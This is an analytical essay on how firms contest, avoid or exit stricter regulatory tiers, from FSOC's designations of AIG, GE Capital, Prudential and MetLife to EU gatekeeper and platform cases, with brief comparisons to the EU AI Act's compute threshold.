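# How firms avoid risk-tier designations, from systemically important banks to AI compute thresholds

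## What a risk-tier designation is and why firms try to avoid one

A risk-tier designation is a legal decision or automatic classification that places a firm, service or model in a more strictly regulated tier. Legislators use designations when they think a few companies or products could do far more damage than the rest, and applying the strictest rules to everyone would cost too much. Financial regulators designate banks and insurers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The European Union designates the largest online platforms, and its AI Act of 2024 has a stricter tier for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

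Designation is expensive, so firms try to avoid it. Some have sued the regulator or sold off large parts of their business. Others have lobbied for a different rule, stopped growing just below a size threshold, or shrunk for the few days when the regulator measures them. Most of the evidence comes from finance, where the current rules date from the 2008 crisis. The AI tiers are much newer, and much of what we can say about how firms avoid them is still prediction.

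### The 2008 crisis and the Dodd-Frank Act

In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the insurer American International Group (AIG) nearly did. AIG had sold more credit default swaps, contracts that pay out when a borrower defaults, than it could cover. The US government bailed it out with $182 billion. Fortune's *AIG's CEO Says Maybe It's Not "Too Big to Fail" Either* (2016) describes that rescue as the driving force behind the decision to extend bank-style oversight to some companies that are not banks. Gelzinis (2017) concludes from Lehman and AIG that systemic risk can build up outside traditional banks. Robert Benmosche, AIG's chief executive when it was designated, told an industry conference that federal regulation of AIG's holding company, the group's parent, would have prevented the near-collapse (Carrier Management, 2013).

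Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created two routes into the stricter tier. Under the first, any bank holding company with $50 billion or more in total assets came under enhanced rules automatically, without any finding that it was dangerous. The House Financial Services Committee later called this a "de facto designation" of those banks as systemically important financial institutions, or SIFIs. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve apply individual standards to banks with $100 billion or more.

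Under Section 113 of the Act, a nonbank can be designated only by a vote of the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Treasury Secretary chairs the council, which includes the federal financial regulators, an independent insurance expert and several state regulators. At least two-thirds of the voting members then serving must agree, including the chair. The statutory text, in the U.S. Code's *Authority to require supervision and regulation of certain nonbank financial companies* (2011), allows designation if members find that the company's "material financial distress" could threaten US financial stability, or that the nature, size, interconnectedness or mix of its activities could.

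Before voting, members must consider ten listed factors, including the company's leverage (roughly, how much it borrows relative to its own capital), its links to other large financial firms, its importance as a source of credit, its reliance on short-term funding and how far other agencies already regulate it. An eleventh item lets them consider any other risk-related factor, and none of the factors has a numerical threshold.

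The company gets written notice and an explanation, and has 30 days to ask for a hearing. FSOC must decide within 60 days of that hearing. The company then has 30 days to sue. The court may decide only whether the decision was "arbitrary and capricious", so it reviews the agency's reasoning and procedure but does not reassess the risk itself. FSOC must re-evaluate every designation at least once a year and rescind it if the company no longer meets the criteria for designation.

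FSOC has used this power on four companies: AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife, whose designation a federal judge struck down in 2016. No company is designated now. American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* noted in March 2026 that FSOC had not designated a company in over a decade, and that the last designated firms lost the label under the first Trump administration. Government auditors found that FSOC's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required quarterly meetings. FSOC explained that it had identified no company to designate, according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026). New guidance that would put designation further down the list of options was not final in July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury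 (2026).

### What designation brings

The Federal Reserve supervises designated nonbanks and must apply stricter standards to them than to ordinary financial companies. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced supervision and prudential standards for nonbank financial companies* requires those standards to include capital requirements, which make a company fund itself partly with shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and limits on leverage. Liquidity rules make the company hold enough cash, or assets it can quickly sell, to survive a run. It must also write a resolution plan that explains how it could go bankrupt without causing others to fail, and its exposure to any single outside company may not exceed 25% of its capital. If its resolution plan is still inadequate two years after regulators have imposed tougher requirements, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation can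 order it to sell parts of the business.

The Federal Reserve must also run annual stress tests, which estimate whether the company would still have enough capital after a severe downturn. Benmosche said AIG expected to be tested against a scenario like one in which share prices fell by half, interest rates fell by four to five percentage points, unemployment rose to 12.5% and house prices fell by 10–20%, with the effect calculated for each security.

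These rules constrained banks in practice, sometimes painfully. After regulators rejected parts of Wells Fargo's resolution plan, they restricted some of the bank's activities until it fixed the remaining problems. But more than four years after the first designations, the Federal Reserve acknowledged in its *Report to Congress on Implementation of Enhanced Prudential Standards* that no designated nonbank was yet subject to its capital planning or stress test requirements, and its special standards for insurers were still only proposals. Much of the burden insurers fought was therefore one they expected but had not yet felt.

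The burden can still be real. William Berkley, who ran a rival insurer and had once dealt with Federal Reserve supervision, told the same 2013 conference that a designated company is "less nimble" and at a competitive disadvantage. Investors seem to have agreed in MetLife's case. Shen (2016) reported in *MetLife Ruled Not Too Big To Fail* that the company's shares rose 5% on news of the court ruling.

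### Three kinds of trigger

The $50 billion line for banks is a fixed threshold that anyone can check against a balance sheet, so it is easy to apply and hard to dispute. It is also easy to stay under, because a firm knows exactly where the line is and largely controls its own size.

A composite score combines several indicators. The best-known example is for global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), which must hold extra capital, called a surcharge, based on their score. Under the Federal Reserve's 2015 rule, a bank calculates its surcharge in two ways and applies the higher result. One calculation uses size, interconnectedness, cross-border activity, complexity and substitutability, meaning how hard it would be for others to take over the bank's services. The other replaces substitutability with reliance on short-term wholesale funding and is calibrated to give significantly higher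 surcharges. Such a score probably tracks risk better than total assets alone, but a bank can try to lower it by changing any of several indicators, some of which will be cheaper to change than others.

FSOC votes case by case under section 113, so a company has no fixed threshold to stay just below. It can, however, argue with the regulator, and designating a company takes time, political will and a record that will stand up in court. No nonbanks are currently designated, which suggests that much depends on the people who hold the power to designate them.

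Many systems mix these triggers. European authorities identify banks that matter to a national economy by calculating a score, and they may add others by supervisory judgment (Andrieș, Nistor and colleagues, 2019, *On Becoming an O-SII*). AI laws use the same three kinds of trigger. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to belong in the stricter tier once its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, passes 10^25. The European Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, weighing indicators such as the model's size and number of users. These indicators resemble the components of a composite score, but no formula combines them.

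### The notch

Fixed thresholds create what economists call a notch, a jump in cost at the threshold that makes it unprofitable to be slightly above it. The following figures are hypothetical.

Suppose that crossing $10 billion in assets costs a bank $20 million a year in extra compliance, and that each additional dollar of assets earns 1% a year. A bank that grows from just under $10 billion to $11 billion earns an extra $10 million and pays an extra $20 million, so it is $10 million a year worse off than if it had stayed put. At $12 billion the extra earnings reach $20 million and it breaks even. Only beyond that does growth pay. The width of the losing stretch is the annual cost divided by the return on each extra dollar:

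$20 million ÷ 0.01 = $2 billion

If the return were 0.5%, the stretch would be $4 billion wide. If the return stayed at 1% but compliance cost only $5 million, the stretch would shrink to $500 million.

If firms follow this arithmetic, researchers should find unusually many of them just below the line, which economists call bunching, and unusually few just above it. Slower-growing firms should be more likely to bunch. A bank growing at 10% a year would go from $10 billion to $12 billion in about two years and might accept the loss. At 2% a year, the same growth would take about nine years, so stopping at $9.9 billion looks much more sensible, unless the bank can jump the gap by buying a competitor.

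A cost that rises gradually does not have this effect. If the bank instead paid half a cent a year for every dollar above $10 billion, each extra dollar would still earn it something. Congress was aware of the problem. In Section 165 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which governs the enhanced standards, it instructed the Federal Reserve to avoid, as far as possible, "sharp, discontinuous changes" in them when a company's risk factors change only slightly. Yet the same section contained the $50 billion threshold.

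### Why a firm might accept the label

Designation can also benefit a company. Creditors who take it as a sign that the government considers the company too big to fail may expect a rescue and lend to it at lower rates. Intelligent Insurer (2017) reported that the research firm CreditSights had regarded AIG's designation as good for AIG's creditors.

*What's the Value of a TBTF Guaranty* (Dewenter and Riddick, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2015) tries to estimate what a too-big-to-fail guarantee is worth to insurers. It covers nine insurers that the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, named as globally systemically important in 2013, and measures how their shares moved around eight related announcements. The shares gained an average of 11.7% beyond what the market would explain, worth $17.2 billion in total, and the riskiest firms gained most. Bondholders'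 returns fell by 2.5%. The announcements start with the AIG bailout, so the result reflects the news that governments would rescue an insurer as well as the value of the later label.

The evidence from banks is more mixed. Andrieș and colleagues studied European banks' share prices around the April 2016 publication of the official list of nationally important institutions. Prices fell at first, which fits the idea that designation is costly for banks. They recovered within days, which the researchers attribute to the banks' too-big-to-fail status.

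*The influence of systemic importance indicators on banks' credit default swap spreads* estimates that the annual price of insuring against default is 44 to 80 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) lower for banks that markets see as too big to fail. If their borrowing costs fell by the same amount, these banks would save $44–80 million a year on every $10 billion of debt. But the paper also suggests that markets pay more attention to a bank's total assets than to whether it is designated a G-SIB. If so, much of the benefit comes from size, and a large firm that avoids the label might keep most of it.

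Regulators are also trying to remove this benefit. FSOC restates in *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) that one of its statutory purposes is to end any expectation that the government will shield a large firm's shareholders and creditors from losses. In 2021 the FSB concluded that reforms since the crisis had reduced moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. *Too-big-to-fail banks mostly a thing of the past, say regulators* reports that banks' funding costs had risen as investors came to expect losses instead of rescues.

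AIG is the standard example of a firm that did not mind being designated. In July 2013 it told FSOC that it would not contest the designation, while Prudential asked for a hearing. PropertyCasualty360 (2013) reported that Benmosche had welcomed the designation. Three years later his successor, Peter Hancock, said that the issue "doesn't even make the top 10" of AIG's strategic concerns, even as the activist investor Carl Icahn was calling the extra regulation a "tax on size". Insurance Journal (2016) reported that Hancock thought the federal rules were not what kept AIG from returning more money to shareholders, that fighting them would distract management, and that regulators around the world would watch the company closely anyway. None of his reasons concerned cheap funding.

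He was willing to reconsider his acceptance once the capital rules were final, and after the MetLife ruling he had said that AIG was "reserving judgment" on whether to seek an exit. His successor welcomed FSOC's decision to rescind the designation in 2017. AIG was also in the weakest position to contest its designation, given what it had cost the public in 2008, so its attitude is weak evidence about how other firms see the trade-off.

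### What counts as avoidance

Avoidance here means any step a firm takes to stay out of a stricter tier or to leave it, whether or not the step is legal and whatever the firm's motives. The important distinction is whether a step reduces the risk the rule targets or only the measured quantity. An insurer reduces the risk when it closes the derivatives business that made its failure dangerous. A bank reduces only the measured quantity when it repays short-term loans on the day of measurement and borrows the money again the next morning.

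The Dodd-Frank Act distinguishes between reducing a threat to financial stability and evading the law. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) must release a company from designation once it no longer poses the threat, so Congress intended companies to be able to leave by becoming less dangerous. FSOC's 2026 proposal would also have it identify, before any designation, steps the company could take to address the threat. A separate antievasion clause in the U.S. Code lets FSOC place a company's financial activities under supervision when they would threaten stability and the company "is organized or operates in such a manner as to evade" the law.

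Many cases fall between real and apparent risk reduction. A firm that sells a risky division becomes safer, but the division still exists, and its buyer may be less closely supervised. A bank approaching a size limit might sell government bonds and keep its riskiest loans, reducing its total assets but making the remaining assets riskier on average. Distinguishing real risk reduction from apparent reduction therefore requires data on both the risk and the measure used for designation, and outsiders can often see only the measure.

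## Challenging a designation in court

In 2015, MetLife sued FSOC over its designation and won. ByteDance, Zalando and Amazon each sued the European Commission over theirs and lost. FSOC had made a judgment about how much damage MetLife's failure could do, while the Commission had relied mainly on user numbers. Designations based on a number are probably somewhat safer in court, but these cases are weaker evidence for that than they first appear.

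### MetLife v. FSOC

In July 2013 FSOC told MetLife, the biggest US life insurer, that it was considering the company for designation. Over the next 14 months staff working for FSOC met MetLife's representatives 12 times, and MetLife submitted more than 21,000 pages of material. The council voted 9–1 to designate it on December 18, 2014. MetLife sued on January 13, 2015, and on March 30, 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rescinded the designation.

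The legal test favored FSOC, because the court could overturn the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious". Under that test, an agency may change its policy as long as it acknowledges the change and gives good reasons for it, as Collyer (2016) explains in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. FSOC lost largely because it had changed its policy and insisted that it had not.

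**Vulnerability to distress.** In 2012 FSOC published guidance on how it would choose companies, which sorted the factors in the Dodd-Frank Act into six categories. It would use size, interconnectedness and substitutability to assess how much a company's distress could hurt the economy, and leverage, liquidity risk and the amount of existing regulation to assess how vulnerable the company was to distress. But when FSOC designated MetLife, it assumed the company was in distress and used all six categories to assess the effects, without considering how likely distress was.

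FSOC replied that the weaknesses that make a company vulnerable also spread its distress to others, and that it had examined them to assess that spread. It also said it had never promised to estimate a probability. Collyer pointed to FSOC's guidance, which described highly leveraged and lightly regulated companies as "more likely to be more vulnerable". At the hearing, FSOC's lawyer added that any change was justified because the analysis MetLife wanted would set an "unduly high and falsely precise" standard. Collyer found that this argument came too late, and that FSOC had originally made the remark in a different dispute, about what the Act required.

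FSOC's worry was reasonable, because the probability that a large insurer will fail is very hard to estimate. AIG kept a high credit rating until the day before its rescue. Collyer held only that FSOC could not tell companies it would assess their vulnerability and then drop the assessment without explanation. She did not rule that the Act requires an estimate of the probability of failure. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had argued for that broader reading in a brief supporting MetLife, according to its case summary, *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*. FSOC could have avoided the problem by announcing the change and defending it, and it has since rewritten the guidance more than once.

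FSOC had also defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of markets severe enough to do "significant damage" to the broader economy. It argued that MetLife's distress could do this if the company's creditors lost money, or if the company sold assets so quickly that prices fell and other owners of the same assets lost money too.

FSOC added up creditors' exposure to MetLife to show the danger they faced. For example, investors held $30.6 billion of securities backed by MetLife's funding agreements, and FSOC wrote that they "could sustain losses". FSOC did not estimate how large the losses would be, which institutions would have to react or how markets would then break down. Judge Collyer concluded that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction."

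MetLife also wanted FSOC to subtract $48.7 billion to account for collateral, the assets that creditors can keep if a borrower defaults. FSOC refused, arguing that creditors who seize collateral may sell it, which would push down prices and hurt other holders of similar assets. This is a good point about how crises spread, but FSOC did not estimate the fall in prices either. It also kept counting the full exposure as a danger to creditors while arguing that collateral shifted the danger to those other holders.

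FSOC had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife, noting that the Dodd-Frank Act requires a cost-benefit analysis in nearby provisions but not in this one. But Judge Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a power-plant rule because the Environmental Protection Agency had ignored costs of about $9.6 billion a year when it decided that regulation was "appropriate". Dodd-Frank uses the same word where it requires FSOC to consider any other "risk-related factors" that it deems appropriate.

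FSOC objected that a company's costs have nothing to do with the risk it poses to the financial system. But MetLife had argued that billions of dollars in new costs could weaken it and make financial distress more likely, and FSOC never answered this argument. FSOC also said that any costs would come from Federal Reserve standards that did not exist yet. Collyer thought this was inconsistent, since FSOC had already assumed the benefits of those standards.

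The requirement to consider costs is the most debatable part of the ruling. It depends on reading "risk" to include the risk that MetLife gets into distress, a reading Collyer took partly from FSOC's guidance. It is also the hardest part for a regulator to satisfy, because FSOC would have had to estimate the cost of rules that another agency had not written.

Collyer rejected one argument, MetLife's claim that it was ineligible for designation. For a company to be eligible, at least 85% of its business must be financial, and MetLife said it fell short because more than 30% of its assets and 25% of its revenue were foreign. Collyer did not rule on MetLife's remaining arguments or decide whether its failure would endanger the economy.

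Treasury Secretary Jack Lew said that he strongly disagreed and that the government would vigorously defend the council's work (Lambert, 2016, *MetLife's 'too big to fail' tag is 'arbitrary, capricious'*). The government appealed that April. The law firm Dechert, which had represented the Chamber of Commerce, predicted in *MetLife Opinion Turns the Tables on FSOC* that a new administration would be in office before the appeals court ruled. The court had still not ruled in January 2018, when FSOC and MetLife jointly asked it to dismiss the appeal. By then Donald Trump was president and MetLife had separated much of its US retail business. No higher court has reviewed Collyer's reasoning.

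### Two EU laws that count users

The European Union adopted two laws in 2022 under which the Commission designates online services largely by size. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must designate any online platform with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, as a "very large online platform", even if the platform can show that it is unusually safe. The platform then has to assess the risks it creates for society, pay for independent audits, publish an archive of its advertisements and offer recommendations that do not depend on profiling.

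The Digital Markets Act is about market power. It imposes extra obligations on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper must meet three requirements, and the law presumes that a company meets each one if it crosses certain thresholds:

| Requirement | Thresholds that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; the same service in at least three member states |
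| An important gateway for businesses to reach users | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position | Both user thresholds met in each of the last three years |

This is a rebuttable presumption. When a company notifies the Commission that it has crossed the thresholds, it can submit arguments that it is an exception. If these arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question, the Commission may open a market investigation. Otherwise it can designate the company without an investigation.

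### ByteDance and TikTok

ByteDance notified the Commission on July 3, 2023, and the Commission designated it as a gatekeeper nine weeks later. TikTok had 125 million EU users in 2022, almost three times the user threshold. In court, ByteDance no longer disputed that it met every threshold, but argued that the numbers overstated TikTok's power.

ByteDance's EU revenue was below €7.5 billion, and it said its market value came mostly from China. It also said its users were not locked in, since about 82% used Instagram as well and 77% used Facebook. TikTok was smaller than either, and Meta and Alphabet had copied its short videos with Reels and Shorts. ByteDance concluded that it was a challenger to the gatekeepers and could not be a gatekeeper itself.

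In *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission* (2024), five judges of the General Court rejected ByteDance's challenge to its gatekeeper designation. They held that the company had to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions were wrong, and that raising doubts was not enough. ByteDance's own data showed that more than 65% of users of each major social network also used two others. If that were enough to rebut the presumptions, hardly any social network could be a gatekeeper. The judges also thought that reaching half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years was a sign of strength, and that a company that started as a challenger could become a gatekeeper.

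ByteDance tried to strengthen its case in court by comparing TikTok with more platforms, including Pinterest, LinkedIn and Reddit. The judges refused to consider these figures because ByteDance had not given them to the Commission during the original procedure. A company that wants to rebut the presumption therefore has to prepare its evidence before it is designated.

The General Court also found that the Commission had wrongly dismissed ByteDance's low EU revenue and its advertising figures as irrelevant. The Commission had also infringed ByteDance's right to be heard by asserting that the company had an "ecosystem" of connected services without giving it a chance to respond. The court upheld the designation anyway because it found that these errors could not have changed the result.

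Collyer, by contrast, had said that either of FSOC's departures from its guidance was enough to overturn the designation. The difference is partly due to who bore the burden of proof. FSOC had to build the case for designating MetLife, so a gap in its reasoning left the decision without support. The Commission started with a presumption that ByteDance agreed had been triggered, and that presumption remained in place even though the Commission answered some of ByteDance's counterarguments badly.

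ByteDance appealed, and in May 2026 its case became the first gatekeeper appeal to reach the EU's top court, the Court of Justice. *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (Foo, 2026) reports that ByteDance's lawyer told the judges that 70–80% of TikTok users also use several other platforms. The Commission's lawyer answered that some groups of users may still depend on TikTok. Courthouse News reported that ByteDance also complained that a law aimed at entrenched companies was catching fast-growing rivals, and that the Commission replied that the law was meant to apply before such platforms became untouchable.

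Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended on October 15, 2026 that it dismiss the appeal. Schrepel notes in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (2026) that Biondi also favored the "high degree of plausibility" test, which requires more than doubt but less than the near-certainty that "manifestly" might suggest. The opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the court.

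### Zalando and Amazon

The German fashion retailer Zalando disputed how its users were counted. More than 83 million people a month used its site, but Zalando sells its own stock as well as hosting other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an online platform under the Digital Services Act. It estimated that about 31 million users were attributable to the other sellers, well below the threshold of 45 million.

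In September 2025, the General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge to its designation (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal*, 2025). Zalando could not tell which of its 83 million users had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission was entitled to count them all. This seems a sensible rule for preventing manipulation, because companies would have a reason to keep unclear data if the regulator then had to accept the lower estimate.

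According to Courthouse News, the judges also rejected Zalando's argument that the term "active recipient", which determines who counts as a user, was too vague. Zalando told heise online, in *Classification as VLOP*, that its curated shop poses no systemic risk. It said it would appeal, and it complained to Euronews (2025) that the law applies unevenly without a common method for counting users. Zalando lost, but this complaint is fair because two similar platforms could report quite different totals if they count differently.

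In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), Amazon challenged the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users, because it had published a user count above that figure and had no grounds to dispute it. It argued before the General Court that online marketplaces cannot create systemic risk because, unlike banks, they are not connected in a system through which failure can spread. The judges replied that "systemic" has a different meaning in the Act, where it refers to the harm a platform can cause to society because it reaches so many people.

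Amazon also claimed that illegal products are more common on small marketplaces. The judges answered that a large marketplace can expose far more people to such products, and that its good record does not guarantee that its checks will keep working. Amazon then suggested that lawmakers could have used qualitative criteria, or a rebuttable presumption like the one in the Digital Markets Act. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it drafted the law and rejected them because deciding case by case would be slower, more expensive and less predictable. Amazon did not dispute the extra time and cost, and the judges accepted these as a good reason for using a numerical threshold.

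The cost argument that had helped MetLife failed for Amazon. Amazon said it would have to make complex changes to its computer systems but did not estimate their cost. The General Court added that consumer protection can justify even large costs. It would have struck down the threshold only if lawmakers' choice had been "manifestly inappropriate", a very hard test for a company to meet. Amazon said it would appeal.

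### Rebuttals that worked, and one that did not

Some companies have avoided designation by persuading the Commission rather than going to court. Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service all crossed the user thresholds in the Digital Markets Act, but the Commission investigated them and decided in February 2024 not to designate them. In September 2023 it had already accepted arguments against designating Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser, without a full investigation.

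Microsoft's evidence gives some idea of what is needed. When ByteDance tried the same argument, the General Court recounted that Microsoft had shown Bing accounted for only 3.6% of search engine activity and was 25 times smaller than Google Search. Edge accounted for 5.8% of browser activity and was ten times smaller than Chrome. TikTok, by contrast, was half the size of its largest rivals.

Opera, a rival browser company, sued the European Commission for refusing to designate Microsoft Edge as a gatekeeper and lost in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). A firm's successful rebuttal can therefore hold up even when a competitor challenges it.

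Apple told the European Commission that Safari was three separate browsers, for iPhones, iPads and Macs, and that only the iPhone version crossed the threshold. The Commission treated them as one service and designated it. Apple did not challenge that decision in court, but it made a similar argument there about the App Store. In July 2026 the General Court ruled that the App Store's versions for different devices are a single service because they all connect app developers with users, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The court also found Apple's legal actions over iMessage inadmissible. If Apple had won on the App Store, other companies could have lowered their user numbers by counting each device separately.

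In June 2026, Meta won a partial victory against the European Commission in a Digital Markets Act case (Euronews, *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission*, 2026). The ruling appears to concern Meta's challenge to the designation of Messenger and Marketplace. If so, a designation that starts from a numerical threshold can still fail in court, at least in part.

### Do numbers survive better in court?

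The cases so far do not show whether challenging a designation in court works. FSOC designated four companies and only MetLife sued, so the American evidence is a single district judge's decision in MetLife's favor. The government dropped its appeal after a change of administration, so we do not know whether the ruling would have survived. In Europe, ByteDance, Zalando, Amazon and Apple lost and Meta partly won, but some of these disputes are not over.

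The courts also had different powers and were reviewing different kinds of decisions. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, Collyer could either dismiss MetLife's suit or rescind the designation, but she could not leave the designation in force while FSOC improved its explanation. The General Court can overlook an error that would not have changed the outcome. FSOC might have kept its designation under the European approach, and the Commission might have lost the ByteDance case because of its mistakes under the American one. Amazon was also challenging a choice made by lawmakers, and courts usually give lawmakers more freedom than they give agencies.

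A better comparison would use threshold-based and judgment-based decisions reviewed by the same court. Opera's case comes closest. Edge met the numerical thresholds, but the Commission used its judgment and left it undesignated, and the General Court upheld that decision too. This is only one case, and a competitor demanding a designation is not in the same position as a company resisting one. Still, it suggests that the court, as well as the thresholds, may help explain the Commission's success.

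Even so, numerical thresholds should make a designation easier to defend in any court that examines a regulator's reasons, because they reduce what the regulator has to prove. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission needs to establish only that a platform has enough users, because lawmakers have already decided that size creates risk. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company that meets the thresholds has to show that it is an exception. FSOC, by contrast, had to explain each step between distress at MetLife and damage to the whole economy, and MetLife could challenge every step.

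But the advantage comes mostly from the burden of proof, and a regulator that relies on judgment can do better than FSOC did. FSOC could have estimated MetLife's potential losses and admitted that it was changing its approach. That would have dealt with two of the three grounds on which it lost, but it would have lengthened a process that already took 17 months from first notice to final vote.

When a designation depends on a threshold, firms can also dispute what the regulator counts. Zalando disputed who counted as a user, and Apple disputed what counted as a single service. AI developers could raise similar questions about training compute. The EU AI Act also lets a developer rebut the presumption that its threshold creates, so the final ruling on TikTok may be the best available guide to how much evidence a court would expect.

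## Restructuring a firm to leave its tier

The other three companies that FSOC designated never sued. Each eventually asked FSOC to release it, and FSOC agreed. By then, GE Capital had cut its assets in half, AIG had shrunk by 9% and Prudential had grown by 17%. A few banks escaped stricter rules without changing their business, by rearranging the companies that owned them.

### GE Capital

GE Capital was the finance arm of the industrial company General Electric (GE). When the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designated it in July 2013, GE Capital was lending to more than 243,000 commercial customers, 201,000 small businesses and 57 million consumers in the United States. FSOC (2016) later described two main dangers behind that decision.

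One danger was a run by lenders. GE Capital had $43 billion of commercial paper outstanding, more than any other US issuer. Commercial paper is short-term debt that a company usually repays by issuing more of it. Many of the buyers were money market funds, which savers treat almost like bank accounts, and FSOC feared that losses on this paper could start a run on the funds too. The other danger was a fire sale like the one FSOC feared at MetLife, because GE Capital might have to sell assets quickly if its lenders left.

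GE Capital began selling businesses in 2013, and in April 2015 GE announced that it would dispose of most of GE Capital's assets. By spring 2016 it had shed about $272 billion of them. The largest piece was Synchrony, a consumer lender with $87 billion in assets, which GE floated on the stock market and then separated completely. GE Capital also sold $99 billion of commercial lending and leasing and $50 billion of commercial real estate. It kept aircraft leasing, energy finance and a business that finances customers of GE's factories.

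| GE Capital | End of 2012 | Early 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $549 billion | $265 billion | −52% |
| Loans and leases | $277 billion | $72 billion | −74% |
| Short-term funding | $98 billion | $14 billion | −86% |
| US deposits | $30 billion | none | −100% |
| Highly liquid assets | $57 billion | $77 billion | +35% |

The change in funding is better evidence of lower risk than the drop in size. In 2012 GE Capital's short-term funding far exceeded its cash and other highly liquid assets, so it could not have repaid all its short-term lenders if they had demanded their money at once. By 2016 it had enough to repay its short-term funding and the $43 billion of long-term debt due within a year. Money market funds no longer held any of its commercial paper.

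Some other improvements were less solid. In 2012, 54 financial institutions had agreed to lend GE Capital up to $49 billion on request. GE Capital later replaced these credit lines with a single $42 billion line from its parent, GE. But GE had its own credit lines with 44 institutions, which GE Capital could draw on unconditionally, so banks might still have had to lend to it in a crisis.

GE also took over or guaranteed almost all of GE Capital's debt. This protected creditors if GE Capital alone got into financial trouble, but not if both companies did at once. FSOC acknowledged this limit but still gave the guarantee considerable weight, arguing that GE Capital was now a smaller part of GE and less likely to get it into trouble.

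In March 2016, GE Capital asked regulators to rescind its designation as systemically important, which no designated firm had tried before (American Banker's *GE Capital Asks Regulators to Rescind SIFI Label*). Three months later, FSOC voted unanimously to rescind it, and Treasury Secretary Jack Lew said this showed that designation was "a two-way process" (FindKnowDo's *FSOC Rescinds "Systemically Important" Designation of GE Capital*).

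Because the Federal Reserve had supervised GE Capital as the owner of a savings institution even before 2013, the company needed both to be released from its designation and to give up its US banks to leave Fed supervision. Afterward no US agency supervised the whole group, although Kansas regulated its American insurers and British regulators oversaw its foreign operations.

### Did designation cause the sales?

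Losing the designation was an explicit goal of the plan that GE announced in April 2015, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *De-Designation of GE Capital is a Milestone for FSOC*. GE Capital had started discussing its plans with FSOC members' staff earlier that year. In July 2015 the Federal Reserve postponed some of its new requirements for GE Capital until 2018, which gave the company time to shrink before it had to comply.

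But GE also gave four commercial reasons for the sales. The market had changed for large finance companies that borrow from investors. Earlier deals, including Synchrony's flotation, suggested that some of GE's assets were worth more to other owners. Prices were good, and GE expected financial benefits from a finance arm that served its industrial businesses. GE did not mention designation in any of these reasons, though stricter regulation was probably part of the change in the market.

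AIG and Prudential offer a rough comparison. FSOC designated them in the same year as GE Capital, and neither broke itself up, so designation alone was not enough to make a company sell half its assets. GE still had a large industrial business without those assets, while an insurer that sells its insurance operations has little left.

Designation probably affected how GE Capital restructured more than whether it did. GE Capital put its US and foreign operations under separate holding companies. It didn't need to do this to sell loans at a good price, but the change addressed FSOC's concern that the group would be hard to wind up. My best guess is that GE would have sold a large part of GE Capital anyway, and that designation made it sell more, and faster.

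Better Markets' *FSOC's De-designation of GE Capital as a Systemically Important Nonbank* (2016), a statement from a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, called the release proof that the Dodd-Frank Act was working as designed. This is a fair reading of what happened to GE Capital, but the effect on the wider financial system is less clear. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought that the cut in short-term funding had removed some risk, but that other risky activities might have moved to firms outside federal regulation. A loan may be less dangerous to the system if its buyer has more stable funding, but FSOC examined GE Capital, not the buyers.

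### AIG and Prudential

GE's plan put pressure on the other designated companies. Carrier Management reported that by May 2015 people were asking AIG's chief executive, Peter Hancock, whether AIG should follow GE's example. AIG and Prudential both eventually left the tier, with much less upheaval than GE.

| | GE Capital | AIG | Prudential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | June 2016 | September 2017 | October 2018 |
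| Total assets in 2012 | $549 billion | $549 billion | $709 billion |
| Total assets before release | $265 billion | $498 billion | $832 billion |
| Short-term funding or debt, share of assets | 18% → 5% | 2.9% → 1.5% | 2.7% → 2.7% |
| Vote | Unanimous | 6–3, one recusal | Unanimous |

GE Capital's short-term figures include deposits, so they are not strictly comparable with the insurers'. Still, the figures show that the insurers had little short-term debt to cut, so they could not copy GE Capital's main improvement.

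AIG made its biggest changes before the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designated it. Its assets fell from $1,048 billion in 2007 to $549 billion in 2012, according to FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* for AIG's release. The unit that had sold the ruinous credit default swaps cut the face value of its derivatives from $1.6 trillion at the end of 2008 to $127 billion four years later.

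AIG's debt then fell by 58% between 2012 and 2016, partly because it sold an aircraft-leasing subsidiary that it was already trying to sell. The subsidiary held about $24 billion of AIG's 2012 debt, and a rival lessor, AerCap, took on most of that debt when it bought the subsidiary in 2014. Excluding the subsidiary, AIG's debt fell by about 36%. AIG also sold a leading mortgage insurer, which reduced the number of customers who depended on AIG.

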